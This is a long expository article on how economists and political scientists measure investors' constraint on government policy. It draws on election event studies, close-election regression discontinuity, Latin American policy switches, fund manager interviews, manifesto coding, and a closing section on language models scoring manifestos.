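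On the afternoon of the 2004 US election, leaked exit polls wrongly suggested a Kerry victory. Bush's chances fell by about 30 percentage points and share prices by 0.7 percent, which implies that share prices would be 2.3 percent higher under Bush than under Kerry. As the real votes came in that evening, Bush's chances rose by 65 points and share prices by 1.3 percent, implying a difference of 2.0 percent. Averaging over every half hour gave 2.1 percent. The leak was useful because it changed investors' expectations for a reason unrelated to the economy. Over a whole campaign, however, a recession might lower share prices and also help one candidate. Michael Herron's study of the 1992 British election has this weakness. Girardi and Bowles report that it used Labour's changing odds to infer that a Labour victory would have cut share prices by 5 to 10 percent.

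Snowberg and colleagues then calculated what a researcher without betting odds might have concluded about the 2004 election. They combined nine reasonable time windows with three guesses at Bush's prior chance of winning (30, 50 and 90 percent). The 27 estimates ranged from minus 7.5 to plus 12.8 percent, and only one was 2.1 percent.

Studying more elections doesn't remove the problem. An earlier study assumed that the candidates in every American presidential election from 1928 to 1996 had equal chances, and found no clear difference between the parties. Snowberg and colleagues used historical betting odds for the same elections and found that share prices rose 3.0 percent in response to a Republican victory. *Minute-by-Minute* (2024) applied the method to election night in 2020, when the odds of a Democratic president moved between about 20 and 90 percent in 30 hours.

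### Narrow wins and narrow losses

Most elections have no usable betting odds, so Girardi (2020), in *Partisan Shocks and Financial Markets*, compared elections that the left narrowly won with elections that it narrowly lost. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, assumes that cases just above and just below a threshold are otherwise alike. A country where the left wins by half a point should resemble one where it loses by half a point, and investors in both should have been equally unsure of the result.

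The design works because π cancels out. In each row of the table above, the change after a win minus the change after a loss is minus 15, the full effect. Girardi therefore doesn't need to know what investors expected, only that they expected much the same before narrow wins as before narrow losses. If investors were slightly better informed, and gave the left a 60 percent chance before its narrow wins and a 40 percent chance before its narrow losses, he would find a difference of minus 12 instead of minus 15. That is a much smaller underestimate than a simple event study would give for elections the left was expected to win.

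His sample covers 758 national elections around the world from 1945 to 2018. He measured the left's margin by its candidate's lead or deficit in votes in presidential elections, and by its share of seats in parliamentary ones. Because parties form coalitions, winning a majority of seats raised the chance of a left-led government by only about 30 percentage points. He corrected for this by dividing the jump in prices at the threshold by the jump in that chance. For example, if prices dropped by 4.5 points at the threshold, the estimated effect of a left-led government would be minus 15 points.

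Girardi found that share prices fell by 12 to 15 percentage points in the two months after a left-wing victory. An earlier draft, Girardi's *Partisan shocks and financial markets* (2018), used a larger sample of 929 elections and put the fall on the first trading day alone at 5 to 7 points. When the draft compares all left-wing wins with all losses, however lopsided, share prices hardly react. The anticipation formula predicts this contrast, since investors can usually predict a landslide.

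Girardi also divided the elections into groups. The figures below compare the month before the election with the month after, excluding movements common to stock markets worldwide.

| Elections | Effect of a left-wing victory on share prices (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | −4.1 | 4.8 |
| Developing countries | −19.8 | 9.8 |
| Before 1990 | −14.7 | 10.0 |
| After 1990 | −13.1 | 4.7 |
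| Market-oriented left | −3.7 | 4.9 |
| Interventionist left | −8.0 | 2.4 |

The last two rows cover only parliamentary elections and leave out the correction for coalitions, so they can be compared with each other but not with the other rows. Girardi used codings of party manifestos to classify the left's programme as market-oriented or interventionist.

In the monthly data, shares fell about twice as far when the left's programme was interventionist as when it was market-oriented, and more than four times as far in developing countries as in rich ones. The standard errors are large enough that either gap could be due to chance. Daily prices give stronger evidence for the gap between programmes. One trading day after the election, the estimate was minus 5.4 points for an interventionist left and minus 0.9 for a market-oriented one.

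Girardi ran two placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist. In one, he moved the threshold for victory to 200 false positions, as if the left had needed, for example, a lead of 12 points to win. In the other, he replaced the real election dates with random ones 500 times. Both tests rarely produced an effect as large as the real one, so the method doesn't seem to generate price falls by itself.

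However, a few dramatic elections account for much of the average. Without the 16 to 21 most influential elections, which in the draft included Allende's victory and François Mitterrand's in 1981, the one-month effect shrank to between minus 6.5 and minus 7.8 points but was still statistically significant. After six months or a year, the estimates vary so widely that they are consistent with either a full recovery or a further collapse.

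The results also apply only to close elections. A left-wing party that wins narrowly may have a weak mandate and a small majority, and investors might react more strongly to an unexpected landslide.

### Parties that moderate beforehand

Regression discontinuity accounts for investors anticipating the election result, but not for politicians anticipating how investors will react. An event study can measure investors' reaction only to the programmes that parties offer. If a party drops its most ambitious plans before the campaign, investors have little to fear from its victory.

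Suppose that when a left-wing party wins unexpectedly, share prices fall by half a percent for each percentage point it promised to add to the tax on profits.

| Situation | Tax rise the party wants | Tax rise it offers | Fall in share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors don't mind, and the party goes ahead | 20 points | 20 points | None |
| Investors mind, and the party goes ahead | 20 points | 20 points | 10 percent |
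| Investors mind, and the party gives way | 20 points | None | None |
| The party doesn't want the tax | None | None | None |

Prices stay steady in three of the four situations, including the first, where the party is free to do as it likes, and the third, where it has given in completely. An economist who sees only the last column can't tell these two apart.

Girardi acknowledges in the draft that his results do not address whether parties adjust their programmes to the reaction they expect. But the results do show that any adjustment is incomplete. If the left and its opponents always adopted identical programmes, as some theories of electoral competition predict, investors would have no reason to care who won.

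The price change after an election depends on the gap between the parties' policies, not on the level of those policies. Prices might fall as much when a left-wing party proposing a 30 percent tax on profits beats an opponent proposing 25 percent as when one proposing 60 percent beats an opponent proposing 55. If fear of investors has pushed both parties from the higher pair of rates to the lower one, the event study will not detect that shift.

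Allende's election is useful evidence because his coalition had not moderated its programme. Girardi and Bowles note that parties in close contests rarely disagree radically about basic economic institutions, which is why surprise victories like his are scarce. The full effect they estimate is about four times Girardi's average for close elections. This estimate suggests how investors might react to the kind of programme that most left-wing parties no longer offer, though one country in 1970 is a weak basis for predicting reactions elsewhere.

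One could also estimate the reaction to programmes that parties withheld from the interventionist group in Girardi's sample, by assuming that the reaction grows in line with how radical a programme is. But parties probably propose interventionist programmes more often where they expect investors to tolerate them, so this method would underestimate the reaction to the withheld programmes.

### Whose loss a price fall measures

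Even a large, well-measured fall in share prices may not constrain a government much. A share price is an estimate of what the owner will receive, and that amount can fall for very different reasons.

If a company earns 100 a year and is worth 1,000 to investors, a new tax that takes 15 of that 100 lowers its value to 850. Its factories, staff and sales can stay the same, and the government has 15 more to spend each year. If investors instead expect strikes or bad management to cut its profits to 85, its value also falls to 850, but nobody gains the missing 15. The event study shows a fall of 15 percent in both cases. In the first case, the fall results from redistribution the government wanted, so ministers might not count it as a cost.

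A third explanation, which Girardi mentions in the draft, is that investors expect the left to help new firms compete with existing ones. That would reduce the value of listed companies and might even increase investment.

Girardi and Bowles tested which explanation fitted Allende's victory. If investors had feared a recession, shares in industries that depend heavily on economic growth should have fallen furthest. If they had feared wage rises, the largest falls should have been in industries with large wage bills. Neither pattern appeared, and nearly every company lost value. They concluded that investors mainly feared losing their property, a reasonable fear, since nationalised firms produced 39 percent of Chile's non-farm output by the 1973 coup. Fear of nationalisation is a fear of redistribution, but it can also stop investment, because few people will build a factory they expect the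 state to take.

After Mitterrand's victory, share prices fell by a third while business investment held up, so the two can move separately. Their timing can also differ, since investment may fall before a tax takes effect and then recover. To find out what a government has to fear, a researcher needs to measure investment as well as prices.

Government bond yields matter more directly to a finance minister than share prices do, because higher yields make it more expensive for the state to borrow. Girardi found that ten-year bond yields moved little after left-wing victories. In high-income countries, the estimated effect a month after the election was close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so a large average increase is unlikely. The estimate for developing countries rests on only 108 elections and has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Borrowing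 costs in these countries, where share prices fell most, could have risen by several points without the study detecting it.

An average near zero can also result from increases after some victories and decreases after others. For example, an independent central bank might raise interest rates in response to a left-wing government's spending, while one under political control might cut them.

### The 2024 American election and the 2025 tariffs

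Amburgey (2025), in *How Election Shocks Impact Markets*, used betting odds from the seven US presidential elections between 2000 and 2024 and removed the movements in the odds that financial and economic news could explain. News that favoured Republicans raised share prices in defence and in traditional energy, such as oil and coal, and lowered them in clean energy. Clean energy shares fell by about 2.4 percent around the debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on 27 June 2024, which damaged Biden's chances.

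When Amburgey used only the election results and ignored the odds beforehand, the effects on traditional energy and defence shares did not last, another sign that an event study can miss a lot if it starts on election day. Employment in mining and some defence manufacturing immediately moved in the same direction as share prices, and employment in oil and clean energy followed after a delay. This suggests that investors were reacting to real effects on these industries. Total employment showed no detectable change, so a president worried about national employment would have had little to fear from these price movements, though a senator from a coal state might have had a lot to fear.

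In April 2025, investors reacted to Trump's tariff announcement rather than to an election. They had expected some tariffs, so researchers again had to isolate the surprise. *Quantifying USA tariffs effect* (2025) describes a study by Benguria and Saffie that split the announcement into expected and unexpected parts. The component they call "round-up" had a disproportionately large effect, with each extra percentage point of tariff lowering share prices around the world by 0.23 percent on average.

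On 9 April, the administration suspended many of the country-specific tariffs for 90 days. According to *Understanding Sectoral Responses to Tariff Uncertainty via a High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (2026), the average American stock in its sample rose by about 8.3 percent that day. The rise doesn't measure the cost of the whole tariff policy, because the government kept a 10 percent tariff on most countries and raised the rate on China to 125 percent. It may also understate how much investors valued the suspension. If they had already thought a suspension was 30 percent likely, its full effect would be nearly 12 percent.

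The government announced the policy before it retreated, so this was not a case of strategic restraint. Share prices can't show why it retreated, but the retreat may change how investors react to later announcements. Suppose a new tariff would cut share values by 15 percent if it stayed in force, and investors think there is a 90 percent chance that the government will back down. Prices then fall by only 1.5 percent when the government announces the tariff. Ministers might conclude that investors don't mind the tariff and decide to keep it in force, and only then would prices fall by the remaining 13.5 percentage points.

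## Left governments in Latin America when foreign money was scarce and plentiful

A fall in share prices after an election shows what investors dislike, but it doesn't show what a government gives up to please them. To measure that, a researcher would ideally reduce investors' influence over a government, keep everything else the same and see whether policy changed. Nobody can run that experiment, but changes in world markets sometimes approximate it.

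Latin American governments depend heavily on foreign money because people in the region save little. How badly they need it varies with US interest rates and commodity prices, which they do not control. When US interest rates are low, investors look for better returns elsewhere, and when oil, copper or soybeans are expensive, exports bring in dollars. A government can then risk annoying foreign investors. When rates rise and commodity prices fall, it needs investors more and they are less willing to invest. Daniela Campello, a political scientist at the Getulio Vargas Foundation in Brazil, bases her 2015 book *The Politics of Market Discipline in Latin America* on this contrast.

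Campello (2018), in *Entre o capital e o voto*, cites research that attributes about half of the capital flowing into Latin America to external conditions. Average real interest rates jumped from 6 percent in 1981 to 14.6 percent in 1982, after the US central bank had tightened policy. It did so to fight American inflation, not in response to Latin American politics. Commodity prices are nearly as independent of local politics. Magud (2026) notes that a country's trade and industrial policies can affect its ordinary terms of trade, the ratio of its export prices to its import prices, whereas world markets set commodity prices.

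### Promises kept and broken

Campello compared what winning presidential candidates promised with what they did in their first year. A broken promise is useful evidence because the promise suggests what the president would have done without the constraint.

*Um giro da direita para a esquerda?* (Cunha Filho, Coelho and Pérez Flores, 2012) describes an earlier version of Campello's study, which covered 89 elections between 1978 and 2006. Campello used media coverage to classify campaigns and policies. Privatisation, deregulation, free trade, an independent central bank and tight budgets counted as right-wing. Higher social spending, redistribution, trade restrictions, industrial policy and limits on paying foreign debt counted as left-wing. Of the 32 presidents who won on left-wing programmes, 20 switched to right-wing policies, while none who won on right-wing programmes switched to left-wing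 policies.

She then estimated how the probability of a switch changed with pressure on the currency in the months around the inauguration. The model also included inflation, the president's constitutional powers, the governing party's age and share of seats, and how much votes shifted between parties. According to Cunha Filho and colleagues, a currency crisis alone could explain 77 percent of the switches. This figure must come from the model rather than a simple count, since 77 percent of 20 is not a whole number. Presidents with strong constitutional powers also switched more often, presumably because they could more easily change course.

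Campello concludes in the book's chapter on switches, *The Politics of Currency Booms and Crises* (2015), that left-wing presidents worried about losing investors' confidence only when dollars were scarce. Those who took office when there was no currency crisis were the most likely to carry out a left-wing programme.

In a 2001 study of 44 of the region's elections, Susan Stokes thought some candidates privately believed in free-market policies and hid this from voters until they had won. If so, they switched policies because they agreed with investors, not because they feared how investors would react. But candidates' hidden beliefs do not easily explain why switches clustered in currency crises. Either more candidates with such beliefs would have to win in bad times, or the crisis itself would have to persuade presidents that their programmes were wrong.

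Ecuador elected one left-wing president when foreign money was scarce and another when it was plentiful. Lucio Gutiérrez, elected in 2002, needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and abandoned his programme. Rafael Correa, elected in 2006 during an oil boom, carried out what he had promised. When told that investors were nervous, he suggested that they take a Valium. The two men may also have differed in conviction, so the comparison illustrates Campello's argument but is a weak test of it. Gutiérrez was also bargaining with the IMF, which stated its conditions openly, so his retreat was only partly a case of anticipated reactions.

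Campello's statistical test has a weakness that the general design does not. Investors may sell a currency because they fear the incoming president, so pressure on it does not come purely from outside. Campello finds that capital flight is more common when the left wins. Some of the crises were therefore reactions to the president's programme rather than independent changes in the government's need for money. This does not necessarily exaggerate her result, because investors should panic most about presidents they expect to keep their promises, and if they judge well, those presidents are the least likely to switch. Still, a cleaner test would compare presidents by US interest rates and commodity prices alone.

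Even that test would have fewer than 32 independent cases, because US interest rates affect the whole region at once. The presidents governed through only a few periods of scarcity and plenty, and ideas about economic policy changed between those periods. Comparing countries with different exposure to the same conditions helps with this problem, and many such comparisons would be more convincing than one. For example, Brazil and Ecuador both enjoyed good times in 2006, but Ecuador depended far more on commodity exports, and its left moved further from what investors wanted.

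### Lula's letter

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva began making concessions to investors before he was elected president of Brazil. In the six months before the October 2002 election, as investors came to expect a victory for his Workers' Party, the stock market fell by more than half and the currency by 40 percent. In his "Letter to the Brazilian People", published that June, Lula promised that his government would respect existing contracts and run a budget surplus, before interest payments, large enough to stop the public debt from growing.

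The letter is a documented but mixed case of anticipation, because Lula was trying to prevent what investors might do to his future government when they had already started doing it. Once in office, he put conservatives in charge of the central bank and the finance ministry. A member of his team, whom Campello quotes in *Currency Crisis, Policy Switch, and Ideological Convergence in Brazil* (2015), described this as "giving up the rings to keep the fingers". That sounds like strategic restraint, since people do not usually describe a policy they like as a sacrifice.

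By the 2006 election, Brazil's left and right had both adopted market-friendly programmes, and investors were indifferent. Campello points out that if everyone knew in advance that investors would prevail, left-wing presidents would never stray far from what investors wanted, and investors would never panic when they won. Presidents still break their campaign promises only because nobody is sure beforehand how tight the constraint will be. A count of broken promises, like an event study, therefore misses any constraint that candidates foresaw.

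### From a difference to a width

The earlier example of a government with ten possible policies shows how outside variation can measure policy space. That government proposed eight of them when a punishment cost it 4, and two when a punishment cost it 16. Suppose that the lower cost applies in a boom and the higher one when foreign money is scarce. Then

policies adopted in the boom − policies adopted in the bad year = 8 − 2 = 6

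The difference estimates how much scarcity narrows the policy space, but it understates the government's total loss to investors in the bad year. The government would adopt all ten policies if nobody could punish it, so it loses eight that year. The difference includes only six of these, because the government gives up the other two even in the boom.

The difference is smaller still when governments look ahead. A new pension lasts longer than an oil boom, so a president who expects oil prices to fall may decide against a new pension even while investors are relaxed. Restraint in good times can also reflect a shared belief in balanced budgets. Kaplan, in *Globalization and Austerity Politics in Latin America*, contrasts Hugo Chávez's heavy intervention in Venezuela's economy with Néstor Kirchner's rigid fiscal discipline in Argentina. Both governed during the commodity boom of the 2000s. Investors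 may have contributed a lot to Kirchner's restraint if he feared the next crisis, but little if he wanted a balanced budget anyway.

### When booms also bring revenue

The most obvious objection to the design is that a boom changes more than a government's need for investors. *Explaining the Rise of the Left in Latin America* notes that resource exports are associated with higher government revenue, so a president who spends more on schools when oil is expensive may simply have more money. Low interest rates also free up money by making public debt cheaper to service.

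Comparing left-wing governments with right-wing ones is one way to separate the two effects. Right-wing governments also receive the extra revenue, but they have less reason to fear investors, who already like their programmes. The figures in this table are invented.

| Left-wing policies adopted | Money scarce | Money plentiful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing government | 2 | 8 | 6 |
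| Right-wing government | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If revenue affects both governments equally, it explains two of the left's six extra policies, and the weaker threat from investors explains the other four. That assumption is doubtful, because a left-wing government would probably spend more of any windfall on redistribution, which would make four an overestimate. But if fear of investors also held back the right-wing government in the bad year, four is an underestimate.

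A better reply is to look at policies that do not depend on revenue. Appointing a conservative to run the central bank saves a government no money, yet it was one of the first things Lula did. Suspending payments on the foreign debt would save a lot of money, so a president who was merely short of revenue should find it more attractive in a crisis. Campello notes how few Latin American governments defaulted in the 1980s debt crisis compared with the 1930s. She attributes this to the power of the creditors, who in the 1980s were a small group of large banks backed by the IMF and the banks' own governments.

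These examples make it unlikely that revenue explains everything, but they do not show how much it explains. Campello's main variable records only whether a president switched, so it combines costly policies such as social spending with nearly free ones such as central bank independence. Coding the two kinds separately would be a fairly simple improvement. Fear of investors would be the better explanation if left-wing governments adopted more of both kinds in booms, while revenue would be the better explanation if only the expensive policies varied.

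Honduras offers another check because it imports all its oil and so suffers when oil is expensive. Manuel Zelaya won the presidency in 2005 as a centre-right candidate, during an energy crisis. Venezuela later offered him oil on easy terms, letting Honduras pay 60 percent of the price on delivery and the rest over 23 years at 1 percent interest. In 2008 he joined Chávez's alliance of left-wing governments and raised the minimum wage by about 60 percent. Campello had coded him as keeping to his right-wing programme because she looked only at his first year in office.

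Cunha Filho and colleagues think the same mechanism worked in reverse, with a government short of foreign money moving towards whoever offered it. If so, presidents who turn right in a crisis are not simply discovering which policies work. But this is one case, and Zelaya had publicly criticised free-market reforms in the 1990s, so he may have needed little persuading.

### What fund managers watch

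In her 2000 article *Room to Move*, the political scientist Layna Mosley combined interviews with investors and a statistical analysis of government bond markets in rich democracies. She found that fund managers closely watched a few indicators, mainly inflation and the budget deficit as a share of GDP, but paid little attention to how governments divided their spending. For example, if two governments had the same inflation and deficit, bond investors would not mind if one spent an extra 2 percent of GDP on pensions and the other spent it on warships.

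A single number for the width of policy space would hide this pattern. Mosley found a tight constraint on deficits but a loose one on other policies, such as welfare programmes, so a researcher who studied only one of these would misjudge how much choice the governments had. Her result also applies only to bondholders, who want the state to repay them. Factory owners may care much more about how the state raises the money.

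Mosley did most of the interviews in London and Frankfurt in 1997, after writing to investors she found through directories and journalists. In *Reflections* (2019), she says she would now report more about who refused to talk to her. The statistics agreed with the interviews, which makes a biased sample less worrying. But both kinds of evidence reflect the policies that rich countries had actually adopted. Fund managers may have ignored the details of spending because no government was proposing anything that would have alarmed them.

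Mosley found in later research that investors look at much more in poorer countries, including tax systems, party ideology and who the senior officials are, because they cannot take repayment for granted. This fits Campello's finding that investors see state-oriented left-wing candidates in Latin America as a greater risk, but later research has questioned how consistently investors penalize them. Spanakos and Renno (2009), in *Speak clearly and carry a big stock of dollar reserves*, found no real link between partisanship and perceived credit risk in presidential elections in Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela.

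In *Elections, Ideology and Experience?*, Brooks, Cunha and Mosley (2019) reached a similar conclusion with a larger sample of 117 elections in 47 developing countries between 1995 and 2016. They checked whether the gap between each country's borrowing costs and those of the United States moved unusually in the 90 days before the vote. It did in 27 percent of the elections, compared with the 10 percent that their threshold would produce by chance. The share was 28 percent when a left-wing candidate won and 47 percent when a centrist or right-wing one did. They argue that new left-wing governments make bond prices more volatile, because investors disagree about what will happen, but do not systematically make borrowing more expensive.

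This weakens any claim that investors always punish the left, but is less damaging to Campello, who expects the punishment to depend on world conditions. The period includes the long commodity boom, and averaging good years with bad ones would hide that variation. Ballard-Rosa, Mosley and Wellhausen looked for it in *Contingent Advantage?*, using 245,000 bond issues by 131 governments from 1990 to 2016. They found that political risk limited governments' ability to borrow when money was scarce worldwide, and that investors were less sensitive to it when money was plentiful. Their results support Campello's account of investors with much more data, but the data cover what governments could borrow, not which policies governments gave up.

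## Party manifestos and the range of economic programmes on offer

Campello used campaign promises as evidence of what presidents would have done without pressure from investors. This works only if candidates make their promises without worrying about investors, and Lula's letter shows that some do worry. Political scientists have therefore also looked for signs of constraint in the promises themselves. If fear of investors rules out certain economic policies for any party that hopes to govern, the left should stop offering them, and its programmes should come to resemble the right's, a pattern researchers call convergence.

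Researchers who study the range of economic programmes on offer rely mainly on manifestos, which parties publish before elections. Parties in many countries have published them since the Second World War, so researchers can follow the same parties through decades in which capital became much more mobile.

### From a text to a score

The Manifesto Project, based at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, grew out of a research group that began collecting manifestos in the late 1970s. By 2011 it had coded more than 3,000 of them from over 50 countries, as Lowe, Benoit and colleagues report in *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts* (2011).

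A trained coder divides each manifesto into statements that express one policy idea each. The project calls these quasi-sentences because a statement may be only part of a sentence. For example, "We will raise pensions and cut defence spending" contains two. The coder then assigns each quasi-sentence to one of 56 categories. *Back to the Basics* (Cova 2023) lists these categories under seven broad areas, including the economy, welfare and external relations.

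The project's left-right index counts 13 of these categories as left, such as nationalisation and expanding the welfare state, and 13 as right, such as support for free enterprise. The other 30 count as neither. If L and R are the numbers of left and right statements and N is the number of statements of every kind,

score = 100 × (R − L) / N

A manifesto with only left statements would score −100, but most real ones score between −50 and +50. Suppose two parties compete in two elections, and every manifesto has 200 statements.

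| | Left statements | Right statements | Other statements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left party, first election | 80 | 20 | 100 | −30 |
| Right party, first election | 30 | 90 | 80 | +30 |
| Left party, second election | 60 | 40 | 100 | −10 |
| Right party, second election | 50 | 80 | 70 | +15 |

The gap between the parties fell from 60 points to 25, as the left party moved 20 points towards the centre and the right party moved 15.

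A spread can also fall when neither party has changed its position. Suppose both parties reprinted their first manifestos for the second election and added 200 statements on technology and the environment, which count as neither left nor right. Both scores would halve, and so would the spread, to 30. Lowe and colleagues criticise the index for this and propose a scale that ignores the other statements:

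position = log[(R + 0.5) / (L + 0.5)]

The 0.5 prevents division by zero. On this scale, the reprinted manifestos are still 2.46 apart, while the spread in the table falls from 2.46 to 0.87. A researcher who finds convergence on both scales can therefore rule out padding as the explanation.

Neither scale measures how far a policy goes. A promise to nationalise one railway line and a promise to nationalise every bank each count as one left statement. If a party replaced the second promise with the first because it feared investors, its score would stay the same.

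### Evidence on convergence

*Polarisation or convergence?* (Traber 2024) reviews earlier research on parties' economic positions. Studies of Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark found that parties had moved closer together on the economy, and comparisons across Europe found that the distance between parties had either held steady or shrunk since the 1970s. Studies of what governments did, rather than what parties promised, more often found lasting differences between left and right. Globalisation may be linked to convergence only on certain topics. In 15 European countries between 1970 and 2010, it was associated with more similar attention to state control of the economy, but there was no clear convergence across economic topics as a whole.

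Traber's own data cover 239 elections in 28 European countries from 1980 to 2021. She measured a party's economic position as the share of its statements that favour a strong role for the state minus the share that favour markets, so higher scores are further left, the reverse of the left-right index. She calculated each party's distance from the average position in that election, giving parties with more seats more weight. The average distance shrank during the 1980s and 1990s, reached a low around 2000 and then grew, especially after the financial crisis of 2008. Parties converged strongly in Austria, Denmark, France, Hungary, Sweden and Britain, but hardly at all in some countries.

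Traber also found that parties move apart when the economy is doing badly. Her model predicts that the average distance between them will be 1.25 points larger if the economy shrinks by 2.5 percent than if it grows by 2.5 percent. That equals two or three statements in a manifesto of 200, though she points out that the effect adds up over a long slump. She argues that parties respond to voters' worries about the economy by offering more distinct alternatives. Between late 2007 and early 2009, the share of Europeans who named the economy as their country's most important issue rose from 17 to 49 percent.

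This result fits poorly with a simple theory of investors' power. Governments usually worry most about investment during a slump, so fear of investors should make party programmes more alike just when Traber found them diverging. But she measured only what parties promised. Latin American presidents tended to break left-wing promises during currency crises, and European parties may likewise promise more in a slump and deliver less.

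The earlier convergence is not strong evidence of investors' power either. Traber related the distance between parties to growth and unemployment, not to capital flows, so she did not test whether globalisation had brought the parties closer together. If it had, one would also have to explain why they moved apart after 2000, when their countries' economies were still very open.

When the distance between left and right parties shrinks, either side may have moved. Research on mainstream parties in about thirty established democracies since 1970 found that as economies became more integrated, parties on the right moved towards the economic centre while those on the left mostly stayed where they were. Fear of investors should have had the opposite effect. The researchers attribute the shift to insecure voters wanting more protection from the state. Parties on the right may therefore have been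 anticipating the reaction of voters rather than investors.

Trastulli (2022), in *More Left or Left No More?*, found that the share of social democratic manifestos dealing with traditional left economic goals barely changed for six decades and then rose after 2010. He studied the main social democratic party in each of 369 elections in 20 Western European countries between 1944 and 2021, and the result held for all four versions of his measure. It contradicts the many accounts of social democracy that describe a long retreat from left-wing economics, above all in the 1990s, when leaders such as Tony Blair promoted a "Third Way".

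However, the total combines two opposite trends. Most of the increase came from statements about equality, welfare and education, while social democrats wrote less and less about economic planning, nationalisation and direct controls such as minimum wages. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that investors had not constrained these parties at all, whereas the statements on nationalisation alone might suggest severe constraint.

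Trastulli's figures fit the idea that investors tolerate social spending but punish governments that interfere with ownership. They fit equally well with the idea that social democrats decided state-owned industries worked badly. The figures do show that researchers should study policies separately, because the policies owners fear most are only a small part of any overall left-right score.

### Vague promises and changes of subject

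A party that doubts it can carry out a policy can make the promise vaguer instead of dropping it. A 2026 study looked for this in 293 manifestos by 44 parties in six English-speaking countries between 1970 and 2019. It counted words that sound tentative, such as "probably" and "hoping", and words that sound certain, such as "exact" and "guarantee". Manifestos with more tentative words and fewer words that sound certain scored higher for vagueness.

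An increase of one standard deviation in a country's openness to trade was associated with a 37 percent increase in vagueness. The increase appeared only in statements about the economy, not in those on social or foreign policy. The researchers argue that left-wing parties become vague to avoid blame for promises they may have to break, while right-wing parties do so to keep the support of both free-market enthusiasts and voters who want protection.

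Both explanations involve anticipated reactions, but investors are probably not the main cause. Openness to foreign capital had no clear effect on vagueness. Openness to trade did, mainly because of formal rules such as tariffs and trade agreements rather than the amount of trade. Parties may have been thinking more about treaties than about capital flight.

Word counts are also a crude way to measure vagueness. "We will make the health service fairer and more efficient" contains no tentative words, even though it could mean almost anything. "We have no exact figure and can guarantee nothing" would count as certain because it contains words like "exact" and "guarantee".

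The same research found that parties also shift attention to subjects other than the economy. It used experts' ratings of how much mainstream parties in 30 countries praised ordinary people and attacked elites. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted level of this populist rhetoric was 0.22 in countries with unusually closed economies and 0.30 in highly integrated ones. The pattern held for centrist and right-wing parties but not for left-wing ones. The researchers think that right-wing parties unwilling to offer voters much economic protection instead offer tighter immigration controls and appeals to national identity. If so, a constraint on economic policy could show up in parts of a manifesto that are not about the economy.

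### Convergence without constraint

Even if left and right have clearly moved closer together on the economy, the reason may be a change in voters' views rather than pressure from investors. If most voters come to dislike nationalisation, a left-wing party that wants to win will drop it even if investors have no power. Similarly, Trastulli suggests that voters in Western Europe have moved left on the economy, so the more left-wing manifestos since 2010 do not prove that a constraint has loosened.

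Parties also settle old disputes. Once a country has a national health service, the left no longer needs to promise one in its manifesto, and the right may come to accept it, as many American employers came to accept Social Security. *The Left-Right Ideology*, a project description from the MZES research centre in Mannheim, criticises leading studies for ignoring such changes. The meaning of "left" and "right" shifts as parties compete, while the index uses the same categories for every country and decade. Two parties can therefore converge on the index because their disagreements have moved to subjects it doesn't cover.

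Another problem is that the index mixes economic policy with other issues. *Hierarchical Structured Model for Fine-to-coarse Manifesto Text Analysis* (2018) notes that an unfavourable view of the military counts as left. A party that replaced ten statements in favour of nationalising banks with ten against military spending would keep the same score. Researchers can avoid this by using only the economic categories, but those are not all purely economic. The equality category, which contributed to the increase that Trastulli found, covers racial and sexual discrimination as well as the distribution of income.

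Coders make mistakes too, and some pairs of categories, such as equality and welfare, are especially easy to confuse. Random mistakes make parties look closer together than they are. If coders in the first invented election mistook a tenth of the left statements for right ones and a tenth of the right statements for left ones, the two parties would score −24 and +24, and the spread would be 48 instead of 60. This would not affect the trend much if coders made mistakes at the same rate in every election. If they made more of them in recent manifestos, perhaps because the language had become vaguer, the parties would seem to converge even if they had not changed.

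Manifestos can also differ widely when policy is severely constrained. Parties sometimes make promises they do not expect to keep, to please their members or to have something to concede in coalition talks. The 2026 research on globalisation found that governing parties had more difficulty keeping their promises in highly integrated economies, and that centre-left parties had the most difficulty. A wide range of programmes is therefore poor evidence of a wide policy space, as a calm stock market is of investors' tolerance for a radical programme.

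### Comparing promises with voters' views and later policy

Manifestos are more useful when researchers combine them with surveys of voters and records of what governments did. Suppose that for twenty years, 60 percent of a left-wing party's voters want the state to own the railways. If the country opens its economy to foreign capital and the party soon drops its promise to nationalise them, a change in its voters' views cannot be the reason. If support had fallen to 20 percent, that change could easily be the reason. If the party keeps the promise in its manifesto, wins the election and leaves the railways in private hands, the constraint may have taken effect after the vote, although a lack of money or of seats in parliament could also explain the failure.

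Small parties are a useful baseline because a party with no chance of entering government has little reason to worry about how investors would react to its programme. If small and large left-wing parties gave up on nationalisation at about the same time, they had probably lost faith in it. If only the large ones did, constraint becomes a more plausible explanation, though large parties also need to win more moderate voters.

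In several of Trastulli's models, social democrats who were in government at the time of the election devoted less of their manifestos to left-wing economic goals than those in opposition. He sees this as a sign that responsibility for governing constrains them. But a party in government may also write less about these goals because it has already achieved some of them.

Newspapers provide another record of what parties wanted. Gessler and Hutter (2026) compare manifestos with a new data set built from newspaper articles about 111 election campaigns in 15 European countries. If a policy disappears from a party's manifesto while its politicians still argue for it in the press, the party probably still supports it. Early drafts of manifestos would be better evidence because they could contain promises that the party later removed, and minutes of the drafting meetings might record the reasons.

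### Coding by language models

Few researchers could afford to hand-code all those drafts and articles, so many now hope that language models can do it. On the manifestos themselves, models closely reproduce experts' judgements of where parties stand relative to each other. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used 18 British manifestos from 1987 to 2010, containing 18,263 sentences that political scientists had already coded. Published scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o correlated at 0.98 with the experts' placements of these manifestos on economic issues and at 0.94 on social issues. JEV, the system the paper compares with language models, reached 0.97 and 0.92.

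A model's scores can correlate highly with experts' scores and still mismeasure the spread. If a model halved every expert score, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but every spread would be half its correct width. This would be harmless in a study of trends if the model treated all decades alike. But if it compressed recent manifestos more than old ones, the results would show a convergence that never happened.

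In *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, Corti and Siraj (2026) used three models to score 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election on environmental protection and climate change, then compared the scores for 25 of the parties with ratings from an expert survey. The models put the parties in nearly the same order as the experts, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.86. The spread of the models' scores was 1.01 times that of the experts' ratings for environmental protection and 1.15 times for climate change. But the models placed parties about 0.8 points too far towards the green end of a five-point scale.

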